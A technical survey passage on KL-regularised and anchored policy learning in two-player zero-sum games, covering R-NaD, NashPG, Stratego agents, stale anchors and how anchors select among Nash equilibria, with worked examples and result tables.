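When the pull is weak, the row player's habit mainly changes how the column player plays. Suppose the column player tossed a fair coin. Heads and tails would then earn the row player the same, so the habit would return x to 0.8 however small λ was. The column player would respond by showing more tails. For x to stay near one half, tails must earn the row player just enough extra to cancel the habit, so 2 − 4y = λ log 4, which gives y ≈ 0.5 − 0.35λ.

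The column player also needs an incentive to stay there, which the row player provides by playing heads slightly more than half the time. The second equation gives x as about 0.5 + 0.35λ². When λ falls tenfold, the column player's distance from one half also falls tenfold, while the row player's falls a hundredfold.

At λ = 0.1, the player without the anchor is therefore the more vulnerable one. A best-responding opponent could win 0.069 per round from the column player but only 0.007 from the row player. At λ = 10, the row player is more vulnerable because it hardly leaves its anchor, and a best response would win about 0.6 per round from it. A designer who anchors one side of a game should therefore test the policies of both.

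### Which way round the divergence goes

So far the penalty has been KL(π, τ), which keeps any action that the anchor omits at probability zero. KL(τ, π) allows such actions because it contains no term for them, but it becomes infinite if the policy drops an action that the anchor plays.

Its solution comes from the same Lagrange method as before. The part of the objective that depends on π is Σ π(a) · Q(a) + λ Σ τ(a) · log π(a). Setting its derivative equal to a constant α for every action gives Q(a) + λτ(a)/π(a) = α, and so

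π(a) = λ · τ(a) / (α − Q(a)),

with α chosen to make the probabilities sum to one. In the coin example with action values (1, 0) and the anchor (0.1, 0.9), α is 1.085 at λ = 0.5 and 1.011 at λ = 0.1, which gives the better action its probabilities of 0.59 and 0.91.

Suppose instead that the anchor never plays the better action. Under KL(τ, π), the player maximises π + λ log(1 − π), where π is the probability of the better action. The maximum is at π = 1 − λ for λ below 1, and at zero otherwise. An action the anchor omits can therefore enter the policy, but only if its gain exceeds the penalty for playing the other actions less often.

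Multiplying the condition for each action by π(a) and summing over actions gives α = Σ π(a) · Q(a) + λ. Since no action is worth more than α, no player can gain more than λ by deviating, even if the anchor omits some actions. However, poor actions disappear slowly. When λ is small, an action worth Δ less than the best keeps a probability of about λτ(a)/Δ, whereas under KL(π, τ) its probability falls exponentially as λ shrinks.

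Tree search uses KL(τ, π) without anyone having designed it that way. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, simulates many continuations of a game. At each position it follows the move with the highest score

Q(a) + C · τ(a) · √N / (1 + N(a)),

where τ is a neural network's initial policy, N(a) counts earlier visits to the move, N is their total and C is a constant. Its final policy is each move's share of the visits. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, proved that these shares track the solution of the KL(τ, π) problem. With n moves and a solution that stays constant during the search, no share is off by more than (n − 1)/(n + N).

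*Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (Frankston and Howard, 2026) gives a short explanation. If we ignore the 1 in the denominator and write π(a) for N(a)/N, the score becomes Q(a) + (C/√N) · τ(a)/π(a), which is the derivative of the anchored objective with λ = C/√N. Each simulation goes to the move with the largest derivative, and the extra visit lowers that move's score. The scores gradually level out, and the objective is at its maximum when they are equal.

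Quadrupling the number of simulations therefore halves the pull. In Frankston and Howard's example, two slot machines pay 1 or −1, one with a 60% chance of winning and the other with 40%. The search never stops sampling the worse machine. With C = 1 and a uniform initial policy, the formula gives that machine about 1.25/√N of the visits, or 1.25% after 10,000 simulations.

The driving study by Cornelisse and colleagues also penalises KL(τ, π), measured in the situations the learning policy itself reaches. If a cloned driver makes a needless swerve 1% of the time and the swerve lowers expected reward by 1, the approximation above implies that a policy with λ = 0.1 still makes it about 0.1% of the time. The trained policies drove much better than the anchors, so training corrects many mistakes. The study leaves open how the anchor's randomness affects the result.

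Magnetic mirror descent and piKL-hedge, a regret-minimisation method, use KL(π, τ). Jacob and colleagues chose it because it made the analysis and the programming easier. The names for the two orders of the arguments are not consistent across papers. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the divergence from the old policy to the new one "forward", while Grill and colleagues call the same order "reversed".

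In practice, what happens to omitted actions depends on more than the order of the policies in the KL divergence. A tree search has to visit a move to learn its value, and a move with zero probability in the initial policy gets no exploration bonus to prompt a visit. In Diplomacy, Jacob and colleagues considered at most 30 likely actions per player, drawn from the human model, so their search could not choose anything else. By contrast, a neural network with the usual output layer gives every action some probability. Under KL(π, τ), an action that the anchor plays one time in a million must be worth about 14λ more than one it plays almost always for the two to become equally likely.

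### Anchoring to a known equilibrium

A player who wants to exploit a weak opponent can use an equilibrium as the anchor, if one is available in advance. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy is safe but may win little from the opponent's mistakes. A best response to those mistakes wins the most, but a cleverer opponent could exploit it. A pull towards the equilibrium produces policies between these two.

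In matching pennies, suppose the opponent shows heads 60% of the time and the row player's anchor is the fair coin. With the KL(π, τ) penalty, the row player shows heads with probability 0.60 at λ = 1 and wins 0.04 per round on average. At λ = 0.2, it shows heads with probability 0.88 and wins 0.15 per round, where the maximum is 0.20. Its worst-case loss against a different opponent rises from 0.20 to 0.76 per round. In this game, each extra unit of average winnings adds five units to the worst-case loss, and λ only sets how far the player takes this trade-off.

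Farina and colleagues tested an exploiting agent against an opponent whose policy came from stopping CFR+ early. The agent received repeated samples of the opponent's play, and its objective penalised distance from a precomputed Nash equilibrium. As they weakened the penalty, the agent won more from this opponent but became more exploitable. They regard the method as a scalable way to control this trade-off. It doesn't guarantee a chosen level of safety, so the designer still has to measure exploitability at each setting.

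Jacob and colleagues later described this penalty as a KL divergence, but it uses squared differences between probabilities. Equilibria often omit actions that do badly against good players, and one of those actions may be the best way to exploit a weak player. KL(π, τ) would rule that action out permanently because the penalty for playing it would be infinite, while the squared penalty is finite.

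### Is the bias an error?

When a program should play a zero-sum game as safely as possible, distance from Nash equilibrium is an error, and exploitability measures it. When the goal is to model people, a Nash equilibrium may be the wrong target. Suppose the row player's reward for matching on heads rises from 1 to 9, while the column player's payoffs stay the same. In the new Nash equilibrium, the row player still shows heads half the time, because this keeps the column player indifferent, while the column player goes from showing heads half the time to one time in six. In the quantal response equilibrium at λ = 1, the row player shows heads 76% of the time and the column player 26%. Unlike the Nash equilibrium, it predicts that people will play an action more when its reward rises.

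McKelvey and Palfrey fitted their model to data from a variety of experiments, and it became popular because it could match such data. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, showed that a good match may be only weak evidence for the model. Even under strong assumptions about the players' errors, the general concept can reproduce any pattern of behaviour in any normal-form game (a game written as a table of payoffs). The exponential form with a single λ is more restrictive, since it requires players to choose actions more often when their average payoffs are higher.

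That restriction disappears if the anchors can be chosen freely. Any policies that give every action some probability are a regularised equilibrium when each anchor is proportional to π(a) · exp(−Q(a)/λ), where Q(a) are the action values that result from those policies. An anchor can therefore help to explain behaviour only if it comes from evidence other than the behaviour being explained. Jacob and colleagues meet this condition by training their human models on one set of games and testing the predictions on another.

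Whether the bias is useful also depends on the opponent. In the matching-pennies example at λ = 1, the column player earns 0.12 per round against an opponent who really has the habit of showing heads. The same policy loses 0.33 per round against an opponent who notices the response and always shows tails.

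## Can an anchor made from the learner's own past reach the exact equilibrium?

A fixed anchor keeps play away from equilibrium unless the anchor is itself an equilibrium. Perolat and colleagues remove this bias by replacing the anchor during training. The players learn with fixed anchors until their policies settle at the regularised equilibrium, then adopt those policies as their new anchors and learn again with the same pull strength λ. This method became known as regularised Nash dynamics, or R-NaD.

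The table shows the effect in the biased version of matching pennies, where both players' equilibrium probability is 11/13 (about 0.846). Round 1 is the earlier result with uniform anchors and λ = 1, and three more rounds follow from it. The last column is the total divergence from the equilibrium π* to the players' policies, Σ KL(π*_i, π_i).

| Round | Player 1, first action | Player 2, first action | Total divergence |
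|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.528 |
| 1 | 0.675 | 0.902 | 0.092 |
| 2 | 0.835 | 0.915 | 0.025 |
| 3 | 0.879 | 0.874 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.869 | 0.839 | 0.002 |

Player 2 moves slightly away from equilibrium in round 2, but player 1's move towards it more than makes up for this.

### Why the bias disappears

Let D_k be the total divergence after round k, and let M_k be the amount by which the policies moved in that round, Σ KL(π_i^k, π_i^(k−1)). Perolat and colleagues show that in a two-player zero-sum game

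D_k ≤ D_(k−1) − M_k.

*NashPG* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a short proof, which for a matrix game needs little more than the formula for the anchored solution. By that formula, log( π_i^k(a) / π_i^(k−1)(a) ) equals Q(a)/λ minus a constant. Subtracting the average of this log ratio over the actions of π_i^k from its average over those of π*_i cancels the constant. The result is 1/λ times how much more π*_i would earn than π_i^k against the current opponent. Summed over both players, this difference cannot be negative, because the players' payoffs always cancel and an equilibrium policy guarantees its player at least the equilibrium payoff. The averages over π*_i sum to D_(k−1) − D_k and those over π_i^k sum to M_k, so D_(k−1) − D_k ≥ M_k, which gives the inequality.

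In round 2 of the table, the policies moved by 0.067 and the total divergence fell by the same amount. These two amounts are equal in any matrix game whose equilibrium gives every action positive probability.

Since D_k cannot fall below zero, the movements over all rounds cannot add up to more than the starting divergence, so they must shrink towards zero. By the anchored formula, an action's payoff exceeds the player's average payoff by at most λ times the log of the factor by which the action's probability rose during the round. If no probability rises by more than 1%, no player can gain more than 0.01λ by deviating. A fixed anchor stays some distance from the policy, so a larger gain from deviating can remain available forever. Once a moving anchor and the policy coincide, the penalty is zero and only the original payoffs matter, so the bias vanishes even though λ stays constant.

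When the anchor moves, the strength of the pull mainly affects how fast the agent learns, whereas with a fixed anchor a strong pull also leaves play further from equilibrium. A strong pull makes each round easy to solve but lets play move only a short way, while a weak pull allows longer moves but brings back the risk of circling. Yu and colleagues found this trade-off in Kuhn and Leduc poker, where exploitability after a fixed amount of training was lowest at intermediate values of λ.

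### How fast the current policy converges

This argument assumes that the players solve every anchored game exactly, and it gives no bound on how many rounds they need. Abe and colleagues address both problems with adaptively perturbed mirror descent, which resets the anchor to the current policy after a fixed number of updates, whether or not the policy has settled. To prove convergence rates, they replace the KL divergence with half the squared distance between policies in both the anchor penalty and the trust region.

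With exact payoffs, the gain still available to the players after T updates is of order ln T/√T. This rate requires an interval between resets proportional to ln T and a step size below 2λ/(3λ² + 8L²), where L measures how sharply the payoffs respond to changes in policy. For small λ, the step-size limit is about λ/(4L²), which has the same form as the limit for magnetic mirror descent.

Between resets, the distance to the regularised equilibrium shrinks exponentially, so an interval proportional to ln T leaves only a small error. Apart from that error, the players' possible gain is at most proportional to the distance between the old anchor and the regularised equilibrium it produces. The squared-distance version of the inequality above bounds the sum of the squares of these distances over all resets. When each regularised game is solved exactly, the anchor never moves further than it did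 at the previous reset, so the distance after K resets is at most of order 1/√K. K is T divided by the interval length, so the possible gain is at most of order 1/√T times a logarithmic factor.

Learners that estimate payoffs from sampled games receive noisy values. When the noise has zero mean and bounded variance, Abe and colleagues prove a convergence rate of ln T/T^(1/10). Ignoring logarithms, halving this bound takes 1,024 times as many updates, compared with four times as many under exact payoffs. The guarantee is weak, but in their earlier work the optimistic exponential rule kept circling when payoffs were noisy. In tests on two games where each player plays a separate zero-sum game with every other player, the new method clearly outperformed the exponential rule and its optimistic version, with and without noise.

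When payoffs are exact, accelerated optimistic gradient and the averaging construction of Cai and colleagues have faster guaranteed convergence rates than methods with moving anchors. The accelerated method also uses an anchor, but a fixed one. Each update starts from a mixture of the current policy and the anchor, and the anchor's share shrinks over time. The main advantages of moving anchors are that they tolerate noise and fit easily into ordinary reinforcement learning.

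### What the proofs leave out

Yu and colleagues' convergence theorem covers an exact procedure that solves each round with magnetic mirror descent. Their practical algorithm, NashPG, trains neural networks with PPO and resets the anchor at intervals. It has no convergence guarantee, for three reasons:

- With the KL divergence, the theorem requires an equilibrium that gives every plan of play positive probability, and many games have none.
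- The theorem penalises the divergence between whole plans. NashPG adds up divergences at single decisions, weighted by how often play reaches them, and these weights depend on the opponent.
- NashPG ends each round after a set number of updates instead of waiting for the policy to settle.

R-NaD has the same gap. Its guarantee assumes an exact solution in every round and does not carry over to its neural version.

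Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024), in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, proved that a policy-gradient method, which is closer to the learning rules used in practice, can approach a regularised equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games with hidden information. "Best-iterate" means that the guarantee applies to the best policy found during training, which may not be the last. Because the result concerns the regularised equilibrium, it corresponds to one round of R-NaD and does not cover the sequence of resets.

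For neural networks, then, the case for moving anchors rests on measured exploitability and playing strength.

### Stratego

The first large test was Stratego, a board game in which players cannot see the identities of each other's pieces. Games often last hundreds of moves and, unlike poker, do not divide easily into smaller problems. DeepNash (Google DeepMind, 2022) learned the game from scratch by self-play with R-NaD and used no search. *Stratego Master*, a summary of the work, reports that on the online platform Gravon, DeepNash won 97.1% of 800 games against the strongest existing programs and 84% of its games against expert humans. It ranked third on the platform in April 2022.

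*EMAgnet* (Maidment, Lanier and colleagues, 2026) describes how DeepNash blended gradually from one anchor to the next and used an average of recent network parameters to estimate where each round had settled. The anchors were still separate snapshots.

Three years later, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) reported in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* that their agent, Ataraxos, was vastly superhuman and cost a few thousand dollars to train. They say the earlier multimillion-dollar efforts fell short of the best human players. Ataraxos returns to a fixed anchor, its random-piece rule, and removes the bias by weakening the pull during training.

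The pull weakens according to a power law. The version that Maidment and colleagues use for comparison multiplies the initial strength by (1 + Cs)^(−q), where s is the fraction of training completed and C and q are constants. With C = 100 and q = 1, the pull drops to 2% of its initial strength halfway through training and to 1% at the end. Under a linear schedule, the pull would still have half its initial strength at the midpoint and none at the end. The power law weakens the pull early but keeps enough of it to stop the policy from losing its randomness too soon.

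Ataraxos also searches during play, so its strength is not evidence that its anchor is better than DeepNash's. But it does show that a Stratego agent can surpass the best humans without resetting its anchor to its own past. Also without such resets, Straka and colleagues trained a Generals.io agent with plain policy gradients and an entropy bonus for seven days on four GPUs, and it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. They used the agent's past only after learning, when they deployed an average of its parameters over training because it was consistently stronger than the latest version.

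### A simple baseline that is hard to beat

The large comparison by Rudolph and colleagues included R-NaD. In games with millions of decision situations, it sometimes matched ordinary policy-gradient methods with an entropy bonus but usually did worse. Every method had the same tuning budget of 50 settings per game. In games where a win is worth 1, the ordinary methods did best with entropy weights between 0.05 and 0.2, but popular software libraries default to weights between 0 and 0.01. Earlier studies that used those defaults may therefore have compared moving anchors with a baseline whose uniform anchor was much too weak.

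The comparison is limited because four of its five games are closely related and training stopped after 10 million steps, when all the methods still seemed to be improving. A moving anchor's main advantage, that it leaves no lasting bias, may only appear with longer training.

Yu and colleagues suspected that R-NaD's weak point was its learning rule rather than its moving anchor. The rule, neural replicator dynamics, is a less mature alternative to PPO. When they replaced it with PPO, results got worse in small poker games but improved substantially in larger ones. NashPG applies the same idea more simply. It adds a KL penalty with λ = 0.2 to PPO and resets the anchor every 10,000 updates for 25 rounds (shorter in Kuhn poker), which takes about 20 extra lines of code.

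They measured exact exploitability in Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, 3×3 Abrupt Dark Hex and a version of Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe. NashPG matched the other methods in Kuhn poker and was competitive or better in the other three games. In larger games, they also played the final agents against each other. The table gives NashPG's average payoff, with the standard deviation over five training runs.

| Game | Against a fixed uniform anchor | Against R-NaD |
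|---|---|---|
| Liar's dice | 0.008 ± 0.035 | 0.163 ± 0.041 |
| Battleship | 0.004 ± 0.007 | 0.107 ± 0.008 |
| Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em | 0.111 ± 0.023 | 0.104 ± 0.064 |

In liar's dice and Battleship, where a win is worth 1, NashPG did no better than the fixed anchor. In poker, payoffs are fractions of a stack of 100 big blinds. If each game was a single hand, NashPG won about 11 big blinds per hand from its opponents, while a player who folded every hand would lose only 0.75 per hand on average. These poker agents were probably far from equilibrium, so the result is weak evidence about removing the last of the bias.

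NashPG may also keep some bias. Yu and colleagues list an entropy weight of 0.1 among the settings for all the PPO-based methods. If NashPG used this weight, its agent had a fixed anchor at the uniform policy as well as the moving one, so it would not settle exactly at a Nash equilibrium.

The same paper tests the alternative of weakening a uniform anchor. In Kuhn poker, the researchers lowered λ linearly from 0.2 or 0.4 to 0.001. Exploitability fell at first but rose again as the pull weakened, even when they also reduced the learning rate to zero. They conclude that this approach is inherently unstable with sampled games. Ataraxos is a strong counterexample, so the problem may be the linear schedule, which leaves almost no pull at the end of training.

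### Averaging the network's parameters

Maidment and colleagues compare a moving anchor with both schedules. Their anchor is a network whose parameters are a running average of the learner's, with more weight on recent ones. After each pass over the training data, the anchor moves a small fraction of the way towards the learner. The penalty is the reversed divergence, KL(τ, π).

Averaging networks' parameters does not average their policies, but an anchor does not have to be an exact average. When two networks have similar parameters, their log-probabilities change almost in proportion to changes in those parameters, so the averaged network plays roughly the normalised geometric mean of the two policies. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues used this kind of average for their trailing anchor in small games.

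The researchers gave every method the same tuning budget in each of nine games. Three were standard games: biased rock-paper-scissors, four-card Goofspiel and Kuhn poker. In three "forfeit" versions, players could also choose an action that led to a result worse than any ordinary outcome. In three "control" versions, they had to walk across a small grid to select an action and forfeited if they missed, so most sequences of moves were bad. The table gives exploitability for six of the games, averaged over 24 runs.

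| Game | Uniform anchor, linear decay | Uniform anchor, power-law decay | Moving anchor: latest policy | Moving anchor: the anchor itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.240 | 0.311 | 0.314 | 0.249 |
| Goofspiel | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.015 | 0.007 |
| Kuhn poker | 0.026 | 0.022 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Forfeit rock-paper-scissors | 0.338 | 0.436 | 0.275 | 0.201 |
| Control rock-paper-scissors | 0.367 | 0.500 | 0.281 | 0.179 |
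| Control Goofspiel | 0.683 | 0.429 | 0.280 | 0.105 |

In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the differences were not statistically significant. In the other eight games, the moving anchor or the policy trained with it had the lowest exploitability by a significant margin.

The forfeit games help to explain why. A uniform anchor keeps pulling the learner towards forfeiting, even after the learner has found that this is a mistake. Weakening the pull removes that pressure, but also the pressure to keep mixing rock, paper and scissors. In the control version, the learner escaped from forfeiting only when the pull was already weak, and then settled near a single action. A moving anchor stops favouring forfeits soon after the learner does, so the pull can stay strong. Real games contain many bad moves, which favours a moving anchor, but the underlying games here are tiny.

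The anchor was often less exploitable than the latest policy. Maidment and colleagues observed that learners kept circling near the equilibrium in control rock-paper-scissors, and an average of the policies along the circle lies closer to its centre. In such cases the method works partly by averaging, so its results are not clear evidence that the current policy converges.

### When the bias becomes visible

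*NashDreamer* compares R-NaD with a fixed uniform anchor in two larger games, 13-card Goofspiel and Battleship on a 5×5 board. The researchers estimated exploitability by training opponents against each agent, so the figures, which sum both players' gains, are lower bounds.

| Game and anchor | 10,000 batches | 20,000 batches | 30,000 batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goofspiel, fixed | 0.827 | 0.741 | 0.732 |
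| Goofspiel, R-NaD | 0.742 | 0.448 | 0.356 |
| Battleship, fixed | 1.306 | 1.161 | 1.022 |
| Battleship, R-NaD | 1.416 | 1.326 | 1.155 |

In Goofspiel, the fixed anchor's figure nearly stopped falling while R-NaD's kept falling, as the theory predicts once the bias dominates. In Battleship, the fixed anchor was ahead, and both agents were still improving quickly. The bias probably mattered little there because both were still so far from equilibrium. The fixed-anchor method used one setting for all games, so a weaker pull might have lowered its plateau in Goofspiel.

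The work's main purpose was to train agents partly on games simulated by a learned model of the rules. Training this way reduced R-NaD's figure in Goofspiel from 0.356 to 0.168 and the fixed anchor's in Battleship from 1.022 to 0.817, but made almost no difference to R-NaD in Battleship. In each game, the same anchor worked better with or without the model.

### Stale anchors

A moving anchor can fall too far behind the learner. *GARIP* (Savcı, 2026) defines the lag as the number of updates between the anchor and the current policy. If a policy drifts steadily, its distance from the anchor grows with the lag, and so does the pull. Once the pull outweighs the payoffs, it brings the learner back to an outdated policy that opponents can exploit.

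If R-NaD takes a snapshot every K updates, the anchor's lag rises from 0 to K − 1 and then drops back to 0, so its maximum is twice its mean. A running average that moves a fraction r of the way towards the learner at each update has a constant lag of about 1/r. Among weighted averages of past policies with the same mean lag, one with constant lag has the smallest possible maximum lag.

Savcı tested both types of anchor in the Coin Game, a small grid game adapted to be zero-sum. A run counted as collapsed if a newly trained opponent could earn a positive return against the final policy. Each figure below covers 40 runs, ten at each of four pull strengths from 0.25 to 2.

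| Largest lag | Running average: collapsed | Snapshots: collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 0% |
| 200 | 25% | 25% |
| 400 | 50% | 47% |
| 800 | 75% | 55% |

The two columns agree closely up to a lag of 400, which supports Savcı's view that collapse depends on the largest lag. Snapshots look worse when the anchors are matched on mean lag instead. A running average with r = 0.01 and snapshots with K = 200 both have a mean lag of about 100, but 10 of the 40 snapshot runs collapsed and none of the 40 running-average runs did. Shortening K to 100 removed the difference. Over all the settings tested, the collapse rates were 25% for running averages and 32% for snapshots, a difference within the statistical uncertainty.

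The running-average rates fit a rule that a run collapses once λ times the lag reaches about 400. At a lag of 200, only the runs with λ = 2, a quarter of the total, meet this condition. At 400, those with λ = 1 do too, and at 800 so do those with λ = 0.5. If the same rule holds for snapshots, the ten collapses at K = 200 all came from the strongest pull, and halving either λ or K would have prevented them.

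The number 400 is specific to this experiment. Yu and colleagues saw no divergence when they ran NashPG with λ = 0.2 and 10,000 updates per round, a product of 2,000. A long interval is harmless if the policy settles early, because its distance from the anchor then stops growing. R-NaD's convergence proof requires the policy to settle before each reset. Snapshots become stale when the learner is still drifting at the end of the interval. Whether it is still drifting depends on the learning rate and the game. Savcı did not test the gradual blending that DeepNash used.

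### The running average in small games

In matrix games, Savcı's method takes an optimistic step and then mixes the resulting policy with the average of all past policies, with weight β on the average. After 5,000 updates on random 10×10 games, its exploitability was 0.003, compared with 0.094 for R-NaD and 0.121 for a fixed anchor. These figures are for default settings, and R-NaD did equally well after tuning. In Leduc poker, exploitability was 0.074 with the running average, 0.227 with R-NaD and 0.552 with the fixed anchor, again without tuning R-NaD. The poker figures are for the average policy, so they do not establish that the current policy converges.

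Savcı proved that the current policy converges if the steps are small and it starts close enough to an equilibrium that gives every action positive probability. Convergence from any starting point remains a conjecture, and the policy fails to converge when β is too large. In games with ten actions per player, a share above about 0.05 made the policy and its average agree while both were still far from equilibrium, and learning stalled. The optimistic method without an anchor solved the same games almost exactly. The largest safe share fell from about 0.2 with six actions to 0.02 with twelve.

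An anchor also brings no benefit if self-play does not circle. Savcı trained agents on four board games and measured how often a newly trained opponent beat them. In Connect Four, the opponent won 43% of games with the running average and 44% with snapshots, compared with 79% for plain self-play. In Animal Shogi, a small relative of Japanese chess, plain self-play improved steadily without an anchor. Its final agent lost 25% of games to the new opponent, compared with 43% for the running-average agent, which it beat in 59% of direct games.

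## When equilibria are equally good, which one does the anchor select?

Kuhn poker has infinitely many equilibria. Each player puts in one chip and is dealt one card from a deck of a Jack, a Queen and a King. Player 1 checks or bets one chip. Player 2 can call or fold after a bet, and can check or bet after a check. If player 2 bets, player 1 calls or folds. In equilibrium, player 1 can bluff by betting with a Jack with any probability b from 0 to 1/3. Player 1 must then bet with a King with probability 3b and call with a Queen with probability 1/3 + b. Player 2 has only one equilibrium policy.

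Player 1 plays very differently across these equilibria. With b = 0, player 1 never makes the first bet. With b = 1/3, player 1 always bets with a King, bluffs with a Jack one time in three and calls with a Queen two times in three. Yet player 1 loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand in all of them, because player 2's policy makes bluffing as good as checking. Checking with a Jack loses one chip. Betting with it loses two chips if player 2 has the King and calls, and breaks even on average if player 2 has the Queen, because player 2 calls with a Queen one time in three. The two cases are equally likely, so bluffing also loses one chip on average.

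All equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game give a player the same average payoff, known as the value of the game. *Solving Zero-Sum Games through Alternating Projections* (Anagnostides and Penna, 2020) gives short proofs that any equilibrium policy of one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium policy of the other, and that a mixture of two of a player's equilibrium policies is also an equilibrium policy. A strictly concave measure such as entropy therefore has its maximum at exactly one equilibrium (*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, 2023).

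The regularised equilibrium is unique even in games with many Nash equilibria, so the anchor must select among them. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (2026) proves that, with uniform anchors, the regularised equilibrium is also unique in networks of many players whose payoffs sum to zero.

### The closest equilibrium

For a matrix game with fixed anchors, a short proof shows how the tie breaks. Let π be the regularised equilibrium for anchors τ and pull strength λ, let π* be any Nash equilibrium, and let v be player 1's payoff in it. Neither player can raise its anchored objective by switching to its part of π*, so

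u₁(π*₁, π₂) − λ · KL(π*₁, τ₁) ≤ u₁(π₁, π₂) − λ · KL(π₁, τ₁),

u₂(π₁, π*₂) − λ · KL(π*₂, τ₂) ≤ u₂(π₁, π₂) − λ · KL(π₂, τ₂).

Now add the two lines. The payoffs on the right cancel because the game is zero-sum. On the left, π*₁ earns at least v against any opponent and π*₂ earns at least −v, so the payoffs there add up to at least zero. This leaves

Σ KL(π_i, τ_i) ≤ Σ KL(π*_i, τ_i).

The regularised equilibrium is therefore at least as close to the anchors as any Nash equilibrium is. A player can gain at most λ · log(1/τ_min) by deviating from it. This bound falls to zero as λ does, so play approaches the set of Nash equilibria. The inequality still holds in the limit, so **play tends to the Nash equilibrium closest to the anchors**. This closest equilibrium is unique because the set of equilibria is convex and the divergence is strictly convex in its first argument. The proof assumes that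 the anchors give every action positive probability.

Any equilibrium policy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium policy for the other, so the closest equilibrium consists of each player's equilibrium policy closest to their own anchor. In the limit, player 1's anchor therefore doesn't affect which policy player 2 ends up with. The limit stays the same when the players have different pull strengths, as Jacob and colleagues allow, if both strengths shrink in proportion.

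Matching pennies illustrates the rule if player 1 can also pass, which always earns 0. Player 1's equilibrium policies are those that play heads and tails equally often, with any probability of passing. Suppose player 1's anchor assigns probabilities (0.64, 0.16, 0.20) to heads, tails and passing, and player 2's anchor is a fair coin. In the regularised equilibrium, player 1's policy is (0.54, 0.24, 0.22) for λ = 1 and (0.384, 0.378, 0.238) for λ = 0.1. As λ approaches 0, it converges to (0.381, 0.381, 0.238), the equilibrium policy closest to the anchor.

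Player 2 can exploit an imbalance between heads and tails, so the payoffs correct it, but nothing in the game corrects the chance of passing. Payoffs shift the log-probabilities of heads and tails by opposite amounts relative to passing, so the ratio √(heads × tails)/pass stays at the anchor's value of 1.6 for every λ.

With uniform anchors, the closest equilibrium is the one with maximum entropy. The same principle applies in linear programming, which optimises a linear quantity under linear constraints. Weed (2018), in *An explicit analysis of the entropic penalty in linear programming*, gives a one-player version of the inequality above: the solution with an entropy bonus never has lower entropy than a true optimum. Weed also shows that this solution's distance from the set of optima falls exponentially as the bonus weakens. Convergence can be slower in games because the opponent's policy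 has to move too. In the earlier example of a habit in matching pennies, the column player's distance from equilibrium fell only in proportion to λ.

Maximum entropy is a natural tie-break, but the equilibrium it selects can change when the game lists the same action twice. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) uses the maximum-entropy equilibrium to rate programs against each other, partly because adding a copy of a program to the pool should not change the ratings. In its example, the equilibrium splits the original program's probability equally between the copies. But adding a copy can also change the total probability of the copied action. In the maximum-entropy equilibrium of the pennies game, the probability of passing is a third when there is one way to pass and a half when there are two identical ways. A uniform anchor applies the same tie-break, even if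 the designer doesn't notice.

The proof describes the regularised equilibrium at each λ, not a learner that weakens its pull while it learns. Such a learner is also covered by a proof if distance is measured in a straight line. *Halpern Iteration for Near-Optimal and Parameter-Free Monotone Inclusion* (Diakonikolas, 2020) describes a method that mixes every update with the starting point, whose weight shrinks over time, for example as 1/(k + 1) at update k. The method converges to the solution nearest the starting point, provided that the update, before mixing, never increases the distance between any two points it is applied to. Plain gradient steps in a zero-sum game do not meet this condition.

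### Moving anchors

R-NaD resets its anchors to the current policies, so it is less obvious that the first anchors still matter. Abe and colleagues prove for a family of moving-anchor methods that each round brings play closer to every Nash equilibrium. This shows that play converges to the set of equilibria, but not which equilibrium it reaches.

For many matrix games, the answer follows from a result in the previous section. If a game has a fully mixed equilibrium, then the total divergence from an equilibrium falls in each round by exactly the amount that the policies move. That amount is the same for every equilibrium. Let S be the sum of these movements over all rounds, τ the first anchors and π̂ the final policies. Then, adding over both players,

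KL(π*, π̂) = KL(π*, τ) − S

for every Nash equilibrium π*. Because π̂ is itself an equilibrium, it can take the place of π*, which gives S = KL(π̂, τ). Hence KL(π*, τ) is larger than KL(π̂, τ) for every other equilibrium. R-NaD ends at the equilibrium closest to its first anchors, whatever the value of λ, as long as each round runs until play settles.

Without a fully mixed equilibrium, the rule can fail at a fixed λ. Suppose player 1 chooses A or B and player 2 chooses left or right. Player 1 wins 1 if the choices are A and right, and every other outcome is worth 0. Player 2 should always choose left, and then any mixture of A and B is an equilibrium policy for player 1. The maximum-entropy equilibrium plays A half the time. Starting from uniform anchors and solving each round exactly, R-NaD ends up playing A 66% of the time when λ = 0.5 and 51% of the time when λ = 0.1. In the early rounds,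 player 2 still sometimes chooses right, which rewards A and shifts player 1 towards it. The anchor resets preserve that shift after player 2 has stopped choosing right. With a weaker pull, player 2 stops sooner, so the shift is smaller.

### Comparing solvers

In *Which Nash Equilibrium?*, Leal tested which equilibrium different algorithms reach in six small games whose equilibria are all known. In the "skewed" game with one safe action, player 1's two risky actions have payoffs [3, −1] and [−1, 1], and the safe one always gives 1/3. At equilibrium, player 1 plays the risky actions with probabilities c and 2c, and the safe one with probability 1 − 3c.

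Two of the methods compared, CFR+ and fictitious play, output an average policy. CFR+ is a variant of counterfactual regret minimisation that resets negative regrets to zero and gives later iterations more weight in the average (*Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization*, 2018). In fictitious play, each player best-responds to the opponent's average play so far. All the methods started from uniform play.

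| Game and quantity measured | Maximum entropy | R-NaD | CFR+ | Fictitious play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennies with one safe action: chance of the safe action | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.000 |
| Pennies with two safe actions: chance of either | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.000 |
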